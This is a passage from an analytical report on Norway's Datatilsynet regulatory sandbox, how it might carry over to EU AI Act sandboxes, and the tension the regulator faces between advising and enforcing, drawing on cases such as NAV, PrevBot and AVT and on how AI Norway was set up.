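| (d) The data stay in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can access | Achievable |
| (e) Nobody shares personal data created in the sandbox outside it | Achievable, unless the finished model itself contains personal data |
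| (f) The processing leads to no measures or decisions affecting the people concerned, and does not affect their data protection rights | Achievable when training on old cases, but not if predictions influence live ones |
| (g) The participant protects the data and deletes them when participation or the retention period ends | Achievable, but retraining the model later would need a new legal basis |
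| (h) The participant keeps logs of the processing while it takes part | Achievable |
| (i) The technical documentation describes the training and testing in detail, with results | Achievable |
| (j) The authority publishes a short summary of the project | Easily met, as Datatilsynet published a full report |

Condition (b) is the main obstacle, because only a high-risk system can meet it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. NAV's tool helps decide only whether to hold a meeting, so its link to benefits is indirect. Someone who fails to attend a compulsory meeting could, in the worst case, lose their sick pay. If this is enough to put the tool on the list, the exception for minor tasks does not apply, because it excludes systems that profile people, as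 NAV's does. If the tool is not high-risk, the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to it, so the data cannot be necessary for meeting them.

NAV would also have to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The exit report mentions such data as a possible way to check for bias, but the project did not examine this in depth. Condition (f) would rule out a pilot in which advisers acted on the predictions. NAV could still run the tool without showing advisers its predictions, and compare them with what happened.

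So the result could well have been different. If the tool counted as high-risk and could not be developed without real data, Article 59 would probably have given NAV the legal basis it lacked for developing it. NAV could then have relied on existing Norwegian law to use the tool. *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, calls the article's approach "very restrictive", and the NAV case mostly supports that description.

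Another objection is that Article 59 may not itself satisfy the GDPR. The European Commission's *Recital 140* page presents the article as a legal basis in accordance with two GDPR provisions, one on using data for a new purpose and the other on sensitive data. Both require such a law to be proportionate, and the second also requires specific safeguards. Article 59 has many safeguards, but it covers fields as broad as public health and public administration, and it does not specify whose data or which kinds of data a participant may use. Datatilsynet applied a stricter test to NAV, that the more intrusive the processing, the clearer the law should be. Article 59 does better on this test than the Norwegian laws did because it expressly covers AI development. It is for the courts to decide whether that is clear enough to allow the use of millions of diagnoses or medical notes. The article also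 leaves in place any national law that restricts the use of data to purposes named in that law.

The Omnibus helps with another problem from the NAV project. To check whether the tool discriminated, NAV might have needed sensitive data that the model did not otherwise use, which the exit report described as a conflict between privacy and fairness. The new Article 4a allows such processing under strict conditions, for both high-risk and other systems, and does not require participation in a sandbox.

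### Spain as the closer precedent

If the AI Act sandbox is mainly a place to prepare high-risk systems for the Act, Spain's is the obvious forerunner. The Spanish pilot took 12 high-risk systems, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, drew on the pilot for its December 2025 guidelines on complying with the Act. Norway's exit reports could not offer such guidance because they explain a different law. Shaping Tomorrow, citing the European Parliament's researchers, reports that Spain's was the only AI Act sandbox operating in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they intended to, and 16 had not communicated any plans.

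The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so participants in Spain's sandbox cannot yet show that taking part makes a mandatory conformity assessment faster. Faster assessment is the main practical benefit the Act promises, and its size is still unknown in both Spain and Norway.

### What carries over from Norway

Defenders of the Norwegian precedent can accept nearly all of this and reply that the method of guidance carries over. Officials and developers in an AI Act sandbox will still mostly be working out what general legal language means for one system, which Datatilsynet has done since 2021. The Commission's selection criteria, like Datatilsynet's, also favour projects that benefit society and raise legal questions from which others can learn. The resemblance does not prove that the Commission copied Norway, but it does make Norwegian experience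 relevant.

The NAV project shows that much of the work is the same. Article 59 might have changed the answer on training data, but NAV would still have needed help with the other questions in the exit report: which groups to compare when testing for discrimination, how to explain a prediction, and how to stop busy advisers from automatically approving every recommendation. Datatilsynet brought in the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud to discuss the first question. In its preamble, the Commission similarly expects authorities that protect fundamental rights to join a project when it raises issues within their remit.

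Norway's sandbox has also informed policy discussions where guidance reached the limits of the law. The NAV report called for legislation, and Datatilsynet later used its project with Eika and KPMG as a basis for its input to a Ministry of Finance consultation. Under the AI Act, authorities can similarly recommend changes to the Act in their annual reports.

This reply is strongest where personal data are involved, because the data protection authority then has to take part in the AI Act sandbox. It is weaker for requirements such as robustness and technical documentation, where Spain has more relevant experience. It also concerns only part of a competent authority's job. AI Norway, a unit of the Digitalisation Agency, will host Norway's AI Act sandbox, so even in its own country Datatilsynet will contribute its method to another body's scheme. The Act does not require Datatilsynet to close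 its own sandbox, because Article 57 leaves sandboxes under other laws unaffected.

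## What Norway's experience shows about advising and enforcing at once

Whichever body hosts an AI Act sandbox, some of its advisers will work for authorities that also enforce the law. Datatilsynet has done both since 2021. On a third view of its influence, Norway's main lesson for other regulators is what happens when an enforcer also becomes an adviser.

The main evidence for this view is the study by Paul and Åm. They analysed Datatilsynet's annual reports, all project plans and exit reports up to February 2025, and transcripts of its seminars, and they interviewed three of its officials between August and October 2024. They did not interview participants, rejected applicants or people whose data the projects would use. Officials have some reason to speak well of their own scheme, so their complaints are more informative than their praise. Paul and Åm wanted to know how the officials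 understood their own role, and mostly left open whether that understanding was correct. The study is therefore good evidence of what regulators find difficult about a sandbox, but weak evidence of whether the sandbox works.

### From watchdog to partner

Datatilsynet had a reputation as a strict regulator when it opened the sandbox. In the summer of 2020 it had banned Norway's COVID-19 contact-tracing app for breaching data protection law. It began that case with dialogue and only later turned to an inspection, a ban and public criticism. Regulators often escalate like this, so combining advice with enforcement is not new. But a sandbox makes escalation harder, because Datatilsynet announces in advance that it does not intend to take corrective measures during a project.

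The officials described themselves to Paul and Åm as partners who look for solutions, whereas earlier they would have kept their distance and said yes or no. They also saw themselves as interpreters of vague rules. In a project with the company Simplifai on a tool that sorts and archives public bodies' correspondence, Datatilsynet concluded that a legal basis for archiving with AI does not necessarily cover continued training of the algorithm. With Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, it examined whether the company is responsible under the GDPR for personal data that a travel app stores only on the user's phone.

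Finally, the officials wanted to learn. The hospital trust Helse Bergen brought a finished system for predicting which patients would be readmitted, and the officials expected to learn from the trust's detailed thinking about the legal questions. They hoped this would improve their inspections by helping them know what to ask and where to look, but they gave no example of this happening yet.

Datatilsynet accepts no shared responsibility if a sandbox participant later breaks the GDPR, regardless of the conclusions in the exit report. This leaves the regulator free to enforce the law, but the participant bears all the risk of bad advice.

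### Two difficult cases: PrevBot and AVT

The two roles conflict most when the regulator has to tell a participant that the law doesn't allow its plan. The Norwegian Police University College came to the sandbox with PrevBot, a system for detecting sexual grooming of children in online chatrooms. The developers wanted to train the model on linguistic fingerprints created from live chats, and to use records of past criminal cases for the risk assessment. According to Paul and Åm, Datatilsynet found no legal basis for using the live chats and no sufficient basis in the Police Databases Act for using the case records. One official thought PrevBot could prevent serious crime but could also become "a mass surveillance tool".

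Even so, Datatilsynet did not simply tell the police college to stop. At the launch of the exit report in March 2024, officials said the question of training on real court cases took up 10 to 12 pages, and the answer was less a yes or no than "do it this way". Such a nuanced answer helps a developer find a lawful design, but it is less useful to a member of the public who wants to know whether the police may do such training. It can also let a regulator avoid an open conflict.

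The second case, AVT, was a learning-analytics project by university institutes and municipal bodies. Its system would track pupils' performance in learning apps and give them tailored exercises. The project spent two workshops on the legal basis. One option was to argue that schools needed the data to meet their legal obligation to provide good teaching and help each pupil progress. Datatilsynet disagreed because it was not evident that this obligation strictly required such a data-heavy system. It thought the schools would have to rely on the GDPR's provision on tasks in the public interest, but that Norwegian law did not give this the support it needed.

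Datatilsynet then advised the project to seek a sufficient legal basis through a pending amendment to the Education Act. Paul and Åm see a problematic role conflict in such advice, because the regulator starts to treat the law it enforces as an obstacle to innovation. An official who had worked on the NAV project similarly said that Datatilsynet aimed to press the ministry for changes when legal barriers hindered innovation.

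This criticism is only partly convincing. The GDPR gives data protection authorities the task of advising parliaments and governments on legislation. It is also better for a legislature to decide openly whether schools may train AI on pupils' data than for a regulator to stretch an old provision until it fits. Datatilsynet can tell the legislature that the law does not permit a project and explain what is at stake for the pupils, or it can help the people running the project get the law they want. But helping them makes Datatilsynet an advocate for one side, which is uncomfortably close to what the official described.

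### Staff time, follow-up and undisclosed limits

The officials' most concrete complaint was about resources. Paul and Åm report that in 2023 Datatilsynet had 68 staff, who handled more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. One official said they sometimes had to forgo enforcement to do sandbox work, and called the choice "really challenging".

Agenda Kaupang found the problem less serious than in other sandboxes, because Datatilsynet's sandbox has its own funding, which overall makes up for the project managers it borrows from other departments. The two accounts are compatible, because funding can cover the borrowed hours but cannot quickly replace the experienced people who leave their usual work. Agenda Kaupang also notes that nobody fully covers their tasks. Neither study estimates how many inspections Datatilsynet gave up.

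The pressure has probably grown since then. Mehammer (2026) reports in *KI-genererte klager presser Datatilsynet* that nearly half of the complaints Datatilsynet received in December 2025 were wholly or partly AI-generated, and that these leave it less time for other tasks. The authority has to handle complaints, so a sandbox is easier to cut.

The officials were even more troubled by what happens after a project. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project," one told Paul and Åm. Another thought it fairly unlikely that Datatilsynet would later take enforcement action, given how few inspections it has the resources for. The officials were disappointed that their call for legislation in the NAV case had apparently led to nothing. Without follow-up, Datatilsynet doesn't systematically find out whether participants took its advice, or whether the advice worked.

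Datatilsynet also does not fully disclose its limits on what it accepts. Paul and Åm infer three from the interviews. It turns away clearly illegal projects, it turns away those without considerable public value, and it does not take up issues outside its mandate or the agreed scope. These limits are sensible, but officials would not give details of the projects they had excluded, although the scheme makes openness a condition of entry. Outsiders therefore cannot check where Datatilsynet draws the line between a controversial project such as PrevBot and one too harmful to consider.

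### What participants and outsiders gained

The 2023 evaluation partly makes up for the one-sidedness of Paul and Åm's interviews. Agenda Kaupang held 25 interviews or conversations: 13 with outside experts and representatives of other organisations, six with project participants, four with officials from the ministries that funded the sandbox (three of whom answered by email), and two with Datatilsynet's own staff and managers. Agenda Kaupang also reviewed project documents and had legal and technical specialists read the exit reports. Datatilsynet commissioned the evaluation, which did not examine cost-effectiveness.

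Participants were very positive. They valued how Datatilsynet questioned why they had chosen one solution over another. One said that the project had achieved 80 to 90 per cent of its aims. Some thought that lawyers could have made part of the same assessments, but several said that Datatilsynet's assessments carried more weight. For a small company in a legal grey area, knowing the risks could decide whether it launched a product. Agenda Kaupang concluded that participants were unlikely to have gained as much in any other way. This is plausible, but it relies on the opinions of people who had received months of free help, and there was no comparison group.

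Outsiders gained less, although Datatilsynet justifies the scheme as a way of helping many by helping one. The sandbox's newsletter had grown from about 100 to 600 subscribers, and its podcast usually reached 600 to 800 listeners. Several experts thought it mainly reached people who already followed data protection, whom they called "the congregation". Universities and large technology companies were harder to reach. The exit reports varied a lot in technical depth. They rarely referred to existing practice or to guidance from other data protection authorities, so readers could not easily tell how a conclusion fitted with the rest of the law.

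Datatilsynet's staff knew more about AI and felt able to comment with authority on tools such as ChatGPT. But caseworkers who normally carry out inspections found it hard to switch to advising, and some lawyers did not want to give advice unless they were completely sure of it. Some project managers did not want to lead a second project.

Agenda Kaupang recommended, among other things, that Datatilsynet should

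- strengthen its technical expertise, with its own staff or outside specialists;
- consider using permanent, experienced project managers;
- approve exit reports faster;
- write more detailed reports, perhaps at different levels for different readers, and more analyses across projects;
- consider how to follow up on the need for new rules, both during a project and after it;
- measure the effects of its communication as well as the amount;
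- cooperate more systematically with bodies such as the Digitalisation Agency.

It also raised the question of how Datatilsynet should balance supporting innovation with supervising it, including in the exit reports, but did not propose an answer. Paul and Åm's interviews a year later suggest that the officials were still looking for one.

### The fear of regulatory capture

Critics of sandboxes worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the organisations it supervises rather than the public. Paul and Åm cite the legal scholars Ranchordas and Vinci, who warn of this risk. A company that works closely with officials for months may influence how they see its problems, and dominant businesses may come to define what a good project is. In its defence, Datatilsynet says that it grants no exemptions, publishes its conclusions and can still enforce the law.

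The sandbox offers no exemptions, which would be the most obvious way to favour a participant. But a regulator can also favour a participant by interpreting a vague rule generously, and Datatilsynet looks for projects where the rules are vague.

Publication is a better defence, because other lawyers, journalists and competitors can read the reasoning and object. Datatilsynet's publications so far do not suggest that it has been captured. It told the welfare administration, a police college and a group of public education bodies that they lacked a sufficient legal basis for their plans. Still, outsiders see only the finished report, not the discussion. Paul and Åm point out that the need for trust may tempt officials to tone down their concerns in public. The risk is greater in the newer joint projects with the financial regulator, where some participants write the final report themselves.

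The power to enforce is the weakest part of the defence. Datatilsynet formally keeps all its powers, but it does not intend to use them during a project and rarely has the resources to follow up afterwards. Companies do seem to take those powers seriously, since one participant told Agenda Kaupang that larger businesses can be wary of talking to Datatilsynet. This suggests industry doesn't see the authority as friendly, but their wariness may also keep away some of the companies whose systems most need examining.

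In Norway, influence by the state is probably a more realistic concern than influence by business. Large public bodies dominate the sandbox, and its funders included the ministries responsible for welfare and health, whose own agencies took part. The ministries deliberately avoided steering the scheme, and NAV's unfavourable result suggests that the funding did not make Datatilsynet more lenient. A better test would compare how Datatilsynet handles later complaints about former participants and about similar organisations that did not take part. Neither study does this, and there may be too few cases for a meaningful comparison.

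The published Norwegian cases do not bear out the fear of regulatory capture, though the fear is reasonable. The better-documented problem is that the sandbox takes up the time of experienced staff and nobody checks afterwards what it achieved.

### Who should run an AI Act sandbox?

One response to these problems is to leave the sandbox with the data protection authority and manage the conflict. Genicot argues that data protection authorities should have a key role in AI Act sandboxes, and Denmark planned to extend its data protection sandbox to the Act. This is reasonable because many AI systems use personal data, these authorities already have experience of sandboxes, and participants in Norway valued advice from the body that would judge them later. But the AI Act also covers matters such as robustness, where a data protection authority has less expertise, and Datatilsynet was short of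 technical staff even for its own sandbox.

Norway chose to separate the sandbox's host from the enforcers. On 27 June 2025, the digitalisation ministry placed the AI Act sandbox in AI Norway, part of the Digitalisation Agency, in its letter to Datatilsynet (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025*, 2025). Nkom, the communications authority, will coordinate supervision of the AI market and be Norway's contact point for the EU. The three agencies must set up and run the sandbox under a formal agreement, with a decision-making structure that includes all of them. Datatilsynet is to take part in projects that involve personal data and monitor that part of the system.

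The Digitalisation Agency leads the work on the sandbox. In *Tildelingsbrev 2025* (2025), the parallel letter to that agency, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet tells AI Norway to both promote responsible AI and give guidance on it. The ministry wanted a final proposal for organising the sandbox by 14 November 2025. It also wanted the agencies to agree by that date, in separate work led by Nkom, on who gives which guidance on AI.

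This arrangement should ease some of the tension in Datatilsynet's role, because another body will recruit the participants and promote innovation. But the conflict will remain, because Datatilsynet will still advise on personal data and supervise its use in the same project. Its advice will also have more serious consequences than in its own sandbox, where it is not binding. If a participant in an AI Act sandbox follows careless advice in good faith, the authority might be unable to fine that participant later. The lawyers who dislike giving uncertain advice will therefore have more reason to be cautious.

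Three agencies may also give slower or less consistent answers than one. The ministry seems to have been aware of this risk. When it sent out a draft AI law for consultation, it asked specifically for views on the proposed division of responsibilities, as Nkom notes in its reply. Datatilsynet submitted a statement on 29 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Norway*, an entry in a database of digital regulation.

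The Digitalisation Agency has looked beyond Datatilsynet's scheme for models. Schultz's slides, *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, which date from when the EU deadline was still August 2026, list Lithuania, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as countries whose work on AI Act sandboxes is relevant to the design, and Datatilsynet and Nkom as partners. The reasons Schultz gives for taking part are mostly legal benefits that Datatilsynet cannot offer, such as relief from fines. So even in Norway, officials planned the AI Act sandbox as a new instrument, not just a larger version of Datatilsynet's.

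### Norway's AI law and the future of the two sandboxes

None of these benefits is available in Norway yet, because the AI Act does not apply there until the EEA agreement includes it and Norway has its own AI law. The government had planned for the law to take effect in late summer 2026, but on 2 August Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported a delay. The government intended to consult on the Omnibus changes that autumn and present a bill in spring 2027, a year later than the ministry had told the agencies to expect. That timetable depended on negotiations with the EU about adapting the Act to the EEA. In October, Funderud's *Nye KI-regler* (2026) still described a ban on using AI to interpret employees' emotions as coming to Norway soon.

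AI Norway itself opened on time, in June 2026, under Hans Christian Holte, a former head of NAV. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge* quotes Karianne Tung, the digitalisation minister at the time, as saying it would help organisations that want to use AI but do not know whether they are allowed to, or where to begin. The launch was about advice, and by early December there was no sign that the sandbox had opened. If AI Norway opens one before the law is in force, it can offer little more than Datatilsynet already does, because the protection from fines and the permission to reuse data both depend on the Act.

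Money is less of an obstacle for AI Norway than it was for Datatilsynet. The government has proposed 45.1 million kroner for AI Norway in 2027, about five times the annual budget of Datatilsynet's sandbox in 2022, although that covers the whole body, not just its sandbox. Ruud (2026), in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*, complains that it is easier to see what the money will be spent on than what will be better in Norway afterwards. Agenda Kaupang had a similar concern when it asked Datatilsynet to measure effects as well as activities.

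The government has not announced whether it will keep Datatilsynet's own sandbox. In its letters of June 2025, the Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet mentions it only as an existing scheme. There is a good case for keeping it, because the AI Act sandbox would generally not be open to organisations like NTNU that only want to use a product already on the market. But the two sandboxes would need many of the same lawyers and technologists, and Datatilsynet already finds it hard to spare them from enforcement.
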